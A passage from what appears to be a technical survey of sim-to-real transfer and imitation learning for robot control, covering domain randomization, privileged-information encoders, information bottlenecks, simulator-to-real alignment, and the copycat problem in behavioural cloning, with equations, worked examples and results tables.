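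A policy given the memory of a GRU trained to predict how the plasma would evolve had the best average return in all four columns. In the transformer simulator, its lead over the memoryless policy was within about one and a half standard errors, so it may be due to chance. The result still suggests that a flexible encoder can avoid the loss if it learns from something other than reward. Sonker and colleagues did not include an encoder limited to sums and differences, so it is unclear which approach would transfer better.

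Both available runs on the machine used the policy with the predictive memory. The rotation averaged 10 km/s above a target of about 139 km/s, and the electron temperature averaged 0.56 keV above a target of about 1.4 keV. These averages include the periods when the plasma was still moving towards a new target, so they overstate any lasting offset. Because each task had only one run and no other policy was run on the machine, the results can't show which encoder works best on a real plasma.

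## Changing the training instead of the encoder

In the navigation task, the GRU that failed when friction appeared did about as well as the other encoders once its training included friction. A designer can therefore keep a flexible encoder and change how it is trained. Options include varying the simulator, penalizing the policy for the information it uses, and using recordings from the real machine to teach the encoder what the two environments share.

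### Why varied parameters weaken the force sum

Domain randomization draws the simulator's system parameters $\mu$ from a distribution $\rho$ at the start of each episode and maximises the average return:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid\pi,\mu)}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]\right],$$

where $\tau$ is an episode produced by policy $\pi$ under the parameters $\mu$. The policy does not receive $\mu$, so a number in its weights that suits only one value of $\mu$ costs reward in the other episodes.

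Suppose half the training episodes use a free 20 kg mass and half a 40 kg mass. After a push of 10 newton-seconds, the speed is 0.5 or 0.25 m/s. The force sum has to divide by one fixed number, and its best compromise is 0.375 m/s, which is off by 0.125 m/s every time. Differencing does not have this error, but a sensor with 1 cm of noise makes it typically 0.14 m/s off. The best weighted average gives differencing the weight

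$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_n^2},$$

where $\sigma_v$ is the spread in speed caused by the varying mass and $\sigma_n$ is the noise in differencing. That comes to 0.44 here. With masses of 10 and 40 kg it would be 0.88, and with a single mass it is zero. Randomization thus weakens the fragile feature by degrees, and a narrow range leaves much of it in place.

With a longer history, the policy can do better than any fixed average. If the mass coasts for a second, the distance covered gives its speed to within about 0.014 m/s. A speed of 0.25 m/s then implies a mass of roughly 38 to 42 kg. From then on, the controller can divide the forces by 40 and get a speed estimate with little noise and no lag.

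*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) analyses how well this can work. The simulator is a set of environments, one of which is drawn for each episode, so the best policy for it generally needs memory, as in the epistemic POMDP. The paper bounds that policy's transfer gap, defined here as the difference between the best possible return in the real environment and the policy's return there. For a finite set of clearly distinct environments, the gap grows at most like $\log^3 H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. For less distinct environments, or for infinitely many that vary smoothly, the bound grows roughly like $\sqrt{H}$. In both cases the loss per step shrinks towards zero in long episodes, because the policy can identify its environment early and act almost optimally afterwards.

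The theorem requires the real environment to be one of those in the simulator. It also requires that the policy can get from any state to any other within a bounded expected time, so that early mistakes are reversible. Without this second condition, the loss can grow in proportion to $H$. For example, a walking robot that falls while learning how slippery the floor is can't recover later in the episode.

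### A pushed puck

*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) reported an early success with a recurrent policy on a real robot arm, which had to push a puck to a target on a table. The simulator randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm segment (from a quarter to four times its normal value), the puck's friction and the time between actions. The policy's LSTM received the states and past actions. The value function, used only in training, also received the true simulator parameters.

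| Policy | Success in randomized simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.91 | 0.89 | 28 |
| Current state and the last eight steps | 0.87 | 0.70 | 20 |
| Current state | 0.83 | 0.67 | 12 |
| Current state, trained without randomization | 0.51 | 0.00 | 10 |

Randomization made the largest difference. Memory probably helped too, but the LSTM's lead over the eight-step window on the real arm is only about 1.6 standard errors, and the two policies differ in both context length and encoder type.

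Peng and colleagues also trained LSTM policies with one group of parameters held fixed. The success rate on the real arm fell to 0.64 with fixed segment masses, 0.48 with fixed puck friction, 0.29 with a fixed time between actions and 0.25 without simulated sensor noise. Varying dozens of other parameters did not make up for the one that stayed constant. The last result makes sense, since learning to smooth sensor readings doesn't improve a policy's performance in training when those readings are perfect.

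### Teaching the encoder with the true parameters

A recurrent policy trained this way has to learn from the reward both how to do the task and how to infer the hidden parameters. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) separates the two for a four-legged robot. In the first phase, the policy receives 17 numbers available only in simulation (privileged information), including the payload, the strength of each motor and the friction of the ground. A small network, trained together with the policy, compresses them into a vector $z$ of eight numbers.

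In the second phase, an encoder learns to estimate $z$ from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. It minimises

$$\lVert \hat z_t - z_t \rVert^2,$$

and on the real robot its estimate $\hat z_t$ replaces $z_t$. The training histories come from a robot that walks using the estimate. If the robot used the true $z$, it would nearly always walk well, and the encoder would never train on the stumbles that its own errors cause. This part of the method addresses history shift, while the randomized parameters address environment shift.

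The simulated test used slightly wider ranges than training (payloads up to 7 kg instead of 6, for example) and changed the parameters about once a second. The robot succeeded in 73.5 per cent of episodes when it estimated $z$ from history, compared with 76.2 per cent when it received the true $z$ and 62.4 per cent for a policy trained with randomization but no memory. Half a second of history gave about 80 per cent of the benefit of knowing the parameters. Estimating all 17 numbers instead of $z$ gave a success rate of only 56.5 per cent. This fits Li and colleagues' result that a policy can need far less memory than full identification requires, because the same action is right for many combinations of parameters.

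The real robot weighs about 12 kg and could carry another 12 kg, twice the largest payload in training. With the adaptation switched off, it rarely fell under loads above 8 kg but did not move forward. These indoor comparisons had at most five trials per condition. When the robot crossed an oily sheet, two components of $\hat z$ changed as it slipped and stayed changed after it had recovered its gait, as one would expect if the encoder tracks ground friction.

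### Recent robots

*VIRAL* (Xue, Ben et al., 2025) used the same two phases to train a humanoid robot to walk between two tables, put down one object and pick up another. A teacher policy with access to the full simulated state learned the task first. A student then learned to reproduce the teacher's actions from camera images and joint readings, in simulations with random lighting, materials and camera positions. On the real robot, the student succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive trials without any training on real data.

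For the student, Xue and colleagues compared a policy that received only the current step with two that also received past steps, a feed-forward network and an LSTM. Both history policies did better, and longer windows improved the results further. They ran the comparison in simulation with randomization on, so it does not show whether longer histories also help on the real robot, or whether they would have hurt without randomization.

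Two other choices probably contributed to the good results. Half of the parallel simulations followed the student's own actions, because a student trained only on the teacher's runs was poor at correcting its mistakes. The team also replayed a real grasp in the simulator and adjusted the hands' stiffness, damping and inertia until the simulated fingers moved like the real ones. Training without any visual randomization cut success to 65 per cent of the full version's, but the test simulator used every kind of randomization, which favoured the policy trained with it.

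Arora and Ratha (2026), in *Dynamics Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion via Intrinsic Dynamics Head*, also combined randomization with a teacher and a student. Their student encodes the last 100 observations, or two seconds, with temporal convolutions. They added an output to the policy network that predicts the motor torques, and they penalized the policy when the actual torques differed from the prediction. On a real four-legged robot, this reduced average torque by 10 per cent and mechanical power by 13 per cent, in two runs per policy. The baseline used the same history encoder, so the gains come from the penalty rather than from better use of history.

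The robot also probably doesn't benefit from a better model of its own dynamics. A variant with an untrained torque prediction had similar gains, 17 per cent in torque and 7 per cent in power. Untrained predictions may stay small, in which case the penalty mostly discourages large torques. The weights of the penalty and the prediction loss need retuning whenever the randomization ranges change.

### What a wide range costs

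Randomization can fail completely if its range leaves out the real system. In Char and Schneider's navigation task, varying the agent's mass in training did not protect the GRU from friction, which the training simulator never produced.

A wide training range is more likely to include the real system, but it can lower performance in the conditions the designer most expects. Char and Schneider's full results for the GRU on the spring tasks show both effects. In these tasks, the small range of variation lies inside the large one.

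| Trained on | One mass: fixed | One mass: small | One mass: large | Two masses: fixed | Two masses: small | Two masses: large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | −5.76 | −7.56 | −12.52 | −16.20 | −25.21 | −37.21 |
| Small variation | −5.80 | −7.02 | −9.82 | −17.75 | −22.49 | −31.27 |
| Large variation | −6.08 | −7.25 | −9.44 | −22.41 | −26.63 | −29.34 |

With one mass, training on large variation instead of fixed parameters lowers performance by 0.3 in the original setting and raises it by 3.1 under large variation. This is worthwhile if more than about 9 per cent of episodes have widely varying parameters. With two masses, performance falls by 6.2 and rises by 7.9, so the threshold is 44 per cent. The policy trained on large variation even did worse under small variation than the one trained on fixed parameters. Every policy was trained for a million steps, and longer training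 might reduce the drop in performance.

A memoryless policy trained on randomized parameters performs worse partly because it has to be cautious. Suppose a mass moves towards a wall at 0.5 m/s and the controller can brake with at most 10 newtons. A 20 kg mass needs 0.25 m to stop, and a 100 kg mass needs 1.25 m. A policy without memory that must never hit the wall has to start braking 1.25 m from the wall, whatever the mass. Kumar and colleagues describe their memoryless randomized policy as very conservative. Robots using it covered 1.13 m on average, compared with 1.34 m for the policy that estimated $z$. A history encoder can reduce this caution, but only after the robot has done something that reveals the parameters.

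Heavy randomization can also make training unstable. The usual response is to begin with mild randomization and increase it as the policy improves (Da, Turnau et al., 2025, *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*). Automatic domain randomization does this without manual tuning of the ranges, but a designer must still decide which parameters to vary.

### Charging the policy for information

An information bottleneck requires no list of parameters. It limits how much the policy's internal signal $Z$ can reveal about its input $X$, in the hope that details specific to the training environment are the first to go. In the version that Char and Schneider tested, the policy network turns its input into a random $Z$, chooses the action from $Z$, and trains to maximise

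$$J(\pi) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{X}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(Z\mid X)\,\|\,q(Z)\bigr)\right].$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected return, $q$ is a standard normal distribution, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the distribution of $Z$ departs from $q$. The average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is at least the mutual information between $X$ and $Z$, so penalizing it limits that information.

For one component of $Z$ with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the departure is

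$$\tfrac12\left(m^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right).$$

The penalty is zero if the component ignores the input ($m=0$, $\sigma=1$). It is 0.82 if the network uses the component to signal one of two cases, with means of $+1$ and $-1$ and a standard deviation of 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, this lowers the objective by 0.08, so training keeps the signal only if it improves the return by more than that.

The penalty therefore removes information that doesn't improve training performance enough to outweigh the penalty for keeping it. It is likely to remove a background cloud that has no bearing on the action, but not a spurious feature that predicts good actions in training. With the free 20 kg mass, the penalty doesn't favour differencing over the force sum. It may even favour the force sum if the position sensor is noisy, since passing on noise also increases the penalty. It also discourages the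 policy from keeping both estimates, although the policy could notice a new mass by comparing them.

Char and Schneider added this bottleneck to their GRU policy, with $\beta = 0.1$ in every task. They placed it in the policy network, after the history encoder, and did not change the encoder's design.

| Task | GRU | GRU with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| One mass, fixed to large variation | −12.52 | −12.50 |
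| One mass, small to large variation | −9.82 | −9.57 |
| Two masses, fixed to large variation | −37.21 | −35.34 |
| Two masses, small to large variation | −31.27 | −30.93 |
| Navigation, no friction in training or test | −13.82 | −14.69 |
| Navigation, friction added in the test | −29.85 | −39.57 |
| Tokamak, $\beta_N$, transferred | −31.21 | −32.19 |
| Tokamak, $\beta_N$ and rotation, transferred | −45.91 | −44.24 |

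In the spring tasks, where the test widened the range of parameters already present in training, the bottleneck helped slightly or made no difference. The largest improvement came with two masses and fixed training parameters, but the GRU still performed well below every other method in the study. The tokamak differences are within the variation between training runs.

The damage in the navigation task is much larger than any of the gains. Without friction, a coasting agent keeps its speed, so new position readings add little to earlier ones, and the policy may have learned to neglect them under the penalty. With friction, the agent slows down as it coasts, and the policy needs those readings to track its speed. This explanation is a guess, since nobody examined the trained policies. The return also fell slightly without friction, which suggests that the penalty was too strong for this task.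 Char and Schneider did not tune $\beta$ carefully and expect that a better choice could improve the results. The experiment is evidence against relying on a bottleneck with a default weight to protect against new physics, but a tuned one might do better.

### Aligning the simulator with recordings of the real machine

If recordings of the target system exist, the encoder can learn from both environments. *BIFROST*, which appeared in July 2026, trains one encoder to give similar outputs for simulated and real histories that have similar consequences. Deng and Hanna (2026), in *BIFROST*, base it on bisimulation, a way of comparing states by their rewards and by where they lead. The distance between a simulated state $s_1$ and a real state $s_2$ is

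$$d(s_1,s_2)=\max_a\Bigl\{\lvert R_S(s_1,a)-R_T(s_2,a)\rvert+\gamma\,W_1\bigl(P_S(\cdot\mid s_1,a),\,P_T(\cdot\mid s_2,a)\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

The first term compares the rewards for the same action, and the second compares the probabilities $P$ of the next states. $W_1$ is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. That distance is measured with $d$ itself, so the definition is recursive and takes the whole future into account. The best achievable returns from two states differ by at most $d$, so states that are close under $d$ are about equally valuable.

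The true states of the real machine are unknown, so *BIFROST* approximates the idea with the outputs of a GRU. This approximation has no guarantee on return. One loss trains a predictor of the real reward from either a simulated or a real history. A second trains a model that predicts the next $z$ from the current $z$ and action, and a third reduces the $W_1$ distance between these predictions for matching simulated and real histories. The encoder is then fixed, and the policy trains on $z$ in the simulator with the predicted real reward.

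To get matching histories, Deng and Hanna picked segments of real recordings, set the simulator to the same visible starting configuration, and replayed the recorded actions. Each experiment used 200 recordings, cut into 4,600 to 6,000 segments of about 30 to 45 steps each.

In the free-mass example, suppose the simulated mass is 20 kg and the real one 40 kg. Because both receive the same forces, an encoder that adds up the forces and divides by 40 gives the same output for both, and that output is correct for the real mass. This encoder satisfies all three losses, and a policy trained on it would learn to control a 40 kg mass. With a 60 kg mass, the encoder would fail just as the original force sum did. The method can therefore fit an encoder to one target, but that does not make the encoder robust to targets that nobody has recorded.

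Deng and Hanna tested it on two mazes, using a second simulator in place of the real world, and on two tasks with a cheap real robot arm.

| Method | Maze from above, success | Maze from the robot's camera, success | Pushing a block, success | Matching a pose, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 10.4° |
| Imitation of expert runs from both environments | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 9.2° |
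| Separate corrections for images and dynamics | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 8.2° |
| *BIFROST* | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 7.6° |

The advantage is clearest in the second maze, where both the images and the dynamics differed and the policy had to remember where it had been. On the real arm, the lead over separate corrections is based on three training runs and could be due to chance. The comparison also leaves out domain randomization, which uses no real data, so it does not show whether collecting 200 recordings is a better use of effort than training on a wider range of simulated conditions.

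In another test on the second maze, Deng and Hanna replaced the alignment loss with one that matched only the averages of the predictions. The return after transfer fell from 0.25 to 0.13, while the return in the simulator did not fall. They suggest that the encoder could still use the variance of the predictions to record which environment a history came from.

Pairing fails when small differences between the simulator and the real environment have large effects. If the real gripper holds an object and the simulated one drops it, the two histories no longer have similar consequences, but the loss still trains the encoder to represent them similarly. The encoder can also be wrong in situations missing from the paired data, and a policy that explores the simulator can learn to exploit those errors.

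### Which method for which shift

Domain randomization suits changes in dynamics, sensing or appearance that the designer can name and bound, such as a payload of up to 6 kg or a variable delay. It is more useful with a history encoder, because the policy can then adapt to the case it meets and be less cautious. Training a student on its own histories addresses history shift and is worthwhile even if the environment never changes. Cross-domain alignment suits a single known machine whose differences from the simulator are hard to list but present in recordings. The bottleneck targets irrelevant detail, and so far it has brought small benefits when familiar parameters varied over wider ranges.

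If the simulator doesn't model friction and there are no recordings from the real surface, none of these methods trains the encoder to handle friction. Any protection must then come from the design of the encoder or the policy.

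## Imitation learning: copying the demonstrator's past actions

A policy trained on demonstrations can fail in the same environment where the demonstrator succeeded, even with the same dynamics and sensors. Such policies are usually trained by behavioural cloning, which fits them to predict the demonstrator's next action from the recorded history. That history reveals the demonstrator's earlier actions, and the last action is often the best single predictor of the next one.

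Suppose a driver chooses ten times a second whether to brake or accelerate, and repeats the previous choice in 95 per cent of steps. A policy that always repeats the previous action then scores 95 per cent on held-out recordings. But if a test drive starts at a standstill with the brake on, the policy brakes at every step and the car never moves. A policy that ignores past actions and chooses correctly from the traffic in 90 per cent of steps scores lower, although it would set off. The recordings include moments when the driver pulls away, but these are so rare that getting them wrong barely lowers the score.

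A faster control loop makes copying the previous action even more accurate. The driver in this example changes action every two seconds on average. With 50 choices a second instead of ten, a policy that always repeats the previous action scores 99 per cent on the same driving.

The policy can infer past actions from observations even if it doesn't receive them directly. With the free 20 kg mass, three position readings are enough to recover the force the demonstrator just applied. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the copying of past actions the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it whenever the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover them from the history.

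### When more input makes a policy worse

A year earlier, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) had described a broader problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. In their example, a car's camera also films the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, although the light is an effect of braking. If someone covers the dashboard, the policy has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead.

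The experiments tested this on MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley, on a hopping robot, and on three Atari games. Some policies received the previous action as an extra input, drawn on the screen as a number in the games. The others received random noise in its place, or the ordinary screen. All of them reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. The policies without the previous action earned returns that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Those that received it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the extra input reduced both the held-out error and the score.

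De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Adding the car's past positions improved predictions on held-out data, but the distance driven fell by 46 per cent and the average number of collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5.

To fix this, they search for the inputs that the expert's actions actually depend on. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, then find the best subset either by running the policy with different subsets and comparing the returns, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. On MountainCar and the hopping robot, a few dozen trial runs closed most of the gap, while expert answers closed part of it. In the Atari games, only the trial runs worked, and they require a reward signal, which behavioural cloning does not.

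The method also needs inputs that each describe a separate feature of the scene, which are hard to get from images. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped this requirement in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, working with a two-armed robot that had learned to rely on irrelevant objects.

### Removing the past action from the summary

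Wen and colleagues targeted the previous action specifically and used only recorded demonstrations. During training, a second network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the summary $z_t$, and the encoder $\phi$ learns to prevent this. But if the driver repeats 95 per cent of actions, removing all information about the previous action also removes most of what predicts the current one. The adversary therefore also receives the correct current action $a_t$, so the encoder only has to remove information about $a_{t-1}$ that $a_t$ does not already provide.

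With $F$ for the network that chooses the action, $D$ for the adversary and $\mathcal{L}$ for prediction error, training solves

$$\min_{\phi,F}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(F(z_t),a_t)-\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(D(z_t,a_t),a_{t-1})\bigr]+\lambda B,$$

where $B$ is an information bottleneck penalty like the one in Char and Schneider's tests, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are weights.

The experiments used six simulated robots with hidden velocities. For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained policies with DAgger, an algorithm from 2011. DAgger runs the current policy, gets the right action from the expert for the situations that arise, adds these examples to the training data and trains the policy again.

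| Robot | One observation | Two observations | Two, with adversary and bottleneck | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 812 (500,000 queries) | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −15 | −10 |
| Walker | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| Half-cheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

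Adding a second observation raised the average return on five of the six robots, so history was useful despite the copying. The full method did better than plain cloning on all six, but DAgger with the larger number of queries did better still. An adversary that did not receive the current action removed too much information. On the ant and the half-cheetah, it gave lower returns than plain cloning from two observations, even with the bottleneck.

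Held-out error was a poor guide to performance. On the hopper, the adversary without the bottleneck raised the error in predicting the expert's next action about tenfold but also raised the return from 293 to 683. Wen and colleagues also found that their policies' actions were less predictable from earlier actions than those of plain cloning. With camera images, however, the improvement was not significant.

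This method removes less than withholding past actions from the encoder would, since the encoder can still use past forces to identify the mass.

### The dispute over the cause

De Haan and colleagues attribute the failure to causal confusion, in which the policy misidentifies what caused the expert's actions. Earlier states and actions influence both the brake light and the expert's next decision, so the two are correlated in the recordings. That correlation no longer holds when the policy starts choosing the actions.

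In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues disagreed with de Haan and colleagues. They argued that the policy in de Haan's experiments observes every relevant variable, so no hidden variable distorts the relation between inputs and actions. With unlimited data covering all situations, and a network able to represent the expert's rule, cloning would recover that rule. In practice the network makes some errors, and its actions change its later inputs. A mistaken decision to brake becomes part of the next input and leads to more braking. They therefore saw the failure as a case of history shift that requires no causal error.

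Imitation learning problems can be divided into three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, the network can represent the expert's rule, and more data reduce the error to zero. In the hardest, the network can't represent the rule, and the policy reaches some states that the expert never visits. Suppose the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the expert's histories. Its first error can come at any of $T$ steps, and every later step may also be wrong, so the expected number of errors can grow as $T^2\epsilon$. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, that is up to 100 errors per episode. If an expert corrects the policy on the policy's own histories, and the policy reaches the same error rate there, the expected number can fall to $T\epsilon$, or 0.1.

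In the intermediate case, the network still can't represent the expert's rule, but the expert visits every state at least $1/C$ times as often as the policy does. Plain cloning then makes at most about $TC\epsilon$ errors, which is 5 for $C = 50$. Spencer and colleagues propose running the policy in a simulator to see which states it visits most, then giving demonstrations of those states more weight. For example, the car that never sets off stays at a green light, a situation that appears only briefly in the demonstrations, so those few steps would get a large weight. In theory this also reduces the errors to about $T\epsilon$, without asking the expert anything further.

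| What one adds | If the policy misidentifies causes | If feedback shifts the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| More demonstrations | May help little, because the false cue is present in all of them | Enough if the network can represent the expert's rule and the data cover all situations |
| Expert queries | A few can reveal which inputs matter | Necessary when the policy reaches states the expert never visits and can't represent the expert's rule |
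| Practice in the environment | Returns reveal which inputs matter | Enough, together with the old demonstrations, if the expert sometimes visits the same states |

Spencer and colleagues showed that plain cloning from 25 demonstrations nearly matched the expert on several standard tasks. On the hopper, for example, its return was 3,258 against the expert's 3,554. They also repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had found cloning to be weak, and report reasonable results with better optimisation and different networks. This supports their view that some of the earlier failures came from poor training. Because cloning already did so well, they could not show that their reweighting method helps.

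The two accounts differ most clearly on what unlimited data would achieve. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, found that history could still hurt a policy's performance on a simulated robot arm, even with an endless supply of fresh demonstrations, and left the cause open. This counts against the idea that more data alone is enough, but it does not refute Spencer and colleagues, since even endless demonstrations may leave out the states a faulty policy reaches.

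### When the demonstrator knows more than the policy

Spencer and colleagues accept that causal confusion can occur when the expert uses information hidden from the policy. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) analyses this case with a simple game. One of five levers is correct throughout an episode. The expert knows which one and nearly always pulls it. The policy isn't told, but after each pull it receives a signal, sometimes wrong, of whether the lever was correct.

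Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 2.5 per cent of the time, and the signal is wrong 40 per cent of the time. The policy pulls lever 1 at random and gets a negative signal. Bayes' rule should lower its belief in lever 1 from 20 to 14 per cent. But a cloned policy has learned from histories in which the expert chose every action, so it also counts its own pull as evidence:

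$$P(\text{lever 1}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 + 4 \times 0.025 \times 0.6} \approx 0.86.$$

The policy is now 86 per cent confident in lever 1, which it chose at random and which has just received a negative signal. Each further pull of lever 1 multiplies the odds in its favour over any other lever by $0.9/0.025 = 36$, while a negative signal multiplies them by only two thirds, so the policy keeps pulling the same lever. With this expert, the signals outweigh the pulls in the long run only if fewer than about 3 per cent of the signals are wrong. This fits the simulations by Swamy and colleagues, in which a small change in the error rates could switch cloning from matching the expert to performing at chance, even after 2,000 pulls.

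A policy that trains on histories of its own actions can learn that its pulls are not evidence about the hidden information. In the simulations, a policy that ignored its own pulls matched the expert wherever the signals carried any information. Swamy and colleagues also proved, more generally, that a policy trained this way can match the expert's average reward in the long run if the expert can recover from mistakes and the history eventually reveals the hidden information. The guarantee for cloning is weaker because early errors can affect the rest of the episode.

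They tested this on two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known only to the expert. The half-cheetah policy observed whether it was above or below the target, and the ant policy received the target only at step 200. With a five-step history, cloned policies earned lower returns on both robots, but policies trained with DAgger did not show a similar decline. In *RMA*, Kumar and colleagues had already trained their encoder on the robot's own walking for a similar reason.

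### Expert corrections on a simulated drone

Expert corrections don't always remove the copying. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a policy to fly a simulated drone through forests, using about 5.5 million frames recorded from a planner that had a full map. The policy's typical velocity error on held-out frames was 0.02 m/s, but it failed all 60 test missions.

The policy's inputs included its last velocity command, and Lee tested how much it relied on this by swapping inputs between frames. Replacing the last command with one from another frame typically changed the output by 0.85 m/s, while replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by 0.01 m/s. When Lee retrained the policy without the last command, it copied the measured velocity instead. Removing one input is therefore not enough to prevent copying if another contains nearly the same information.

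One round of DAgger raised the success rate to 21.1 per cent over 180 missions. A second round gave 12.8 per cent, and four other variants gave between 11.1 and 15.6 per cent. On the planner's recordings, the policies still copied their last command. Lee trained each variant only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Besides the copying, the camera's narrow view was a problem. It covered only 73 degrees, and many crashes involved obstacles outside it. Lee added a safety system with no learned parts, which stored 15 seconds of depth readings and overrode dangerous commands. This raised the first DAgger policy's success rate to 52.2 per cent.

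### The same history with different destinations

Recorded driving data can hide copying because the car usually continues as before. To test for copying, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, took 3,888 recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset and added destinations that required the car to go straight, turn or change lane after the same first second of motion. This gave about 9,100 cases, which they ran in a simulator where the planner's actions affected what happened next.

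| Training | Reached original destination | Reached destination, expanded test | Collided, expanded test | Left the road, expanded test | Got stuck, expanded test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 51.0% | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.4% | 4.1% | 32.8% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Both | 58.0% | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

The imitation planner predicts six possible paths from past motion and the map. In the expanded test, it followed the path that ended nearest the destination. When it followed the most probable path instead, it succeeded in 20.6 per cent of cases, so part of the loss came from assuming the most common continuation. However, the imitation planner did not use the destination to predict paths, whereas the combined planner received it as an input. Zhou and colleagues also did not test a planner without history. Their results therefore show that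 the imitation planner adapts poorly to new destinations, but not how much copying past motion contributes to this.

The combined planner reached far more destinations, but it collided or left the road in 49 per cent of cases, compared with about 25 per cent for imitation alone. Some of the cars that got stuck under imitation alone would presumably have crashed if they had kept moving.

### Corrections to a frozen model

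*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) describes a case where copying exactly solves the training problem. A large pretrained model with fixed weights controls a robot, and a human operator takes over when the model makes a mistake. From these takeovers, a small network learns a correction to add to the model's action. If the model proposes $a_b$ and the operator does $a_h$, the target for the correction $\Delta$ is $a_h - a_b$.

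The problem arises if the small network also receives $a_b$ as an input. Its error is then

$$\Delta - (a_h - a_b) = (a_b + \Delta) - a_h,$$

which is the error of a policy that tries to predict the operator's whole action. Learning a correction has become the same problem as cloning the operator. The network can cancel the model's action by copying it with a minus sign, and then has to generate the operator's action itself. More takeovers do not change this equation.

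Suppose the model proposes moves of 5 cm and 4 cm in two takeovers, and the operator moves 6 cm both times. The rule $\Delta = 6 - a_b$ fits both corrections exactly. If the model later proposes 9 cm where 10 cm would be right, this rule subtracts 3 cm and the robot again moves 6 cm. A network that receives neither $a_b$ nor any other useful input would learn the average correction, 1.5 cm, and the robot would move 10.5 cm.

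Guo and colleagues therefore withhold the proposed action $a_b$ from the correction and give it only the length of the proposed move, the camera images and the robot's state. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the model alone succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time. Adding the correction raised this to 95.0 per cent, but a version that also received $a_b$ succeeded only 40.0 per cent of the time. On a real robot that had to insert plugs into sockets, training the correction on two hours of takeovers raised success from 10.0 to 53.3 per cent over 30 trials. Retraining the whole model on the same amount of takeover data reached 20.0 per cent.

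The theorem doesn't rule out that more data could help. With enough takeovers in all relevant situations, a sufficiently capable network could learn the operator's action in all of them, and cancelling the model's action would then do no harm. Withholding $a_b$ also doesn't rule out cancellation, since a large enough network might reconstruct much of $a_b$ from the same images and robot state. The benefit of withholding it probably depends on the correction network being too small to do this. The setting also differs from the copycat problem because the network copies the model's current proposal rather than the operator's past actions.

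## Whether longer histories still hurt robot policies

The copycat experiments of 2019 and 2020 used networks that predict one action at a time. Many robot policies trained on demonstrations now predict a sequence of actions, called an action chunk, and the robot carries out part or all of it before the policy takes in new observations. A diffusion policy produces this sequence by starting from random numbers and removing noise from them in several steps, guided by the observations, until they form a plausible sequence of actions. If half the demonstrators passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network trained by regression tends to predict something close to the average, which steers the robot towards the obstacle, while a diffusion policy can generate a path on one side.

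Three studies disagree about how well robot policies work with long observation histories. The first, from May 2025, found that the policies mostly fail unless they also learn to reconstruct their past actions. The second, from February 2026, attributes the failures to demonstrations that cover too few histories. The third, from June 2026, found that long histories often work with enough data and a suitable network.

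### Too little dependence on past actions

A copycat policy's actions should be easy to predict from its earlier actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, turned this into a measurement. They recorded a policy's runs and trained a small network to predict each action from earlier actions alone, without any observations. They then did the same with the expert's demonstrations. If $\epsilon$ is the small network's mean squared error on held-out runs, the action predictability ratio is

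$$\frac{\epsilon_{\text{expert}}}{\epsilon_{\text{policy}}}.$$

If the error is 0.01 for the expert and 0.005 for the policy, the ratio is 2, which means the policy's actions follow from its past more closely than the expert's do. If the policy's error is instead 0.1, the ratio is 0.1.

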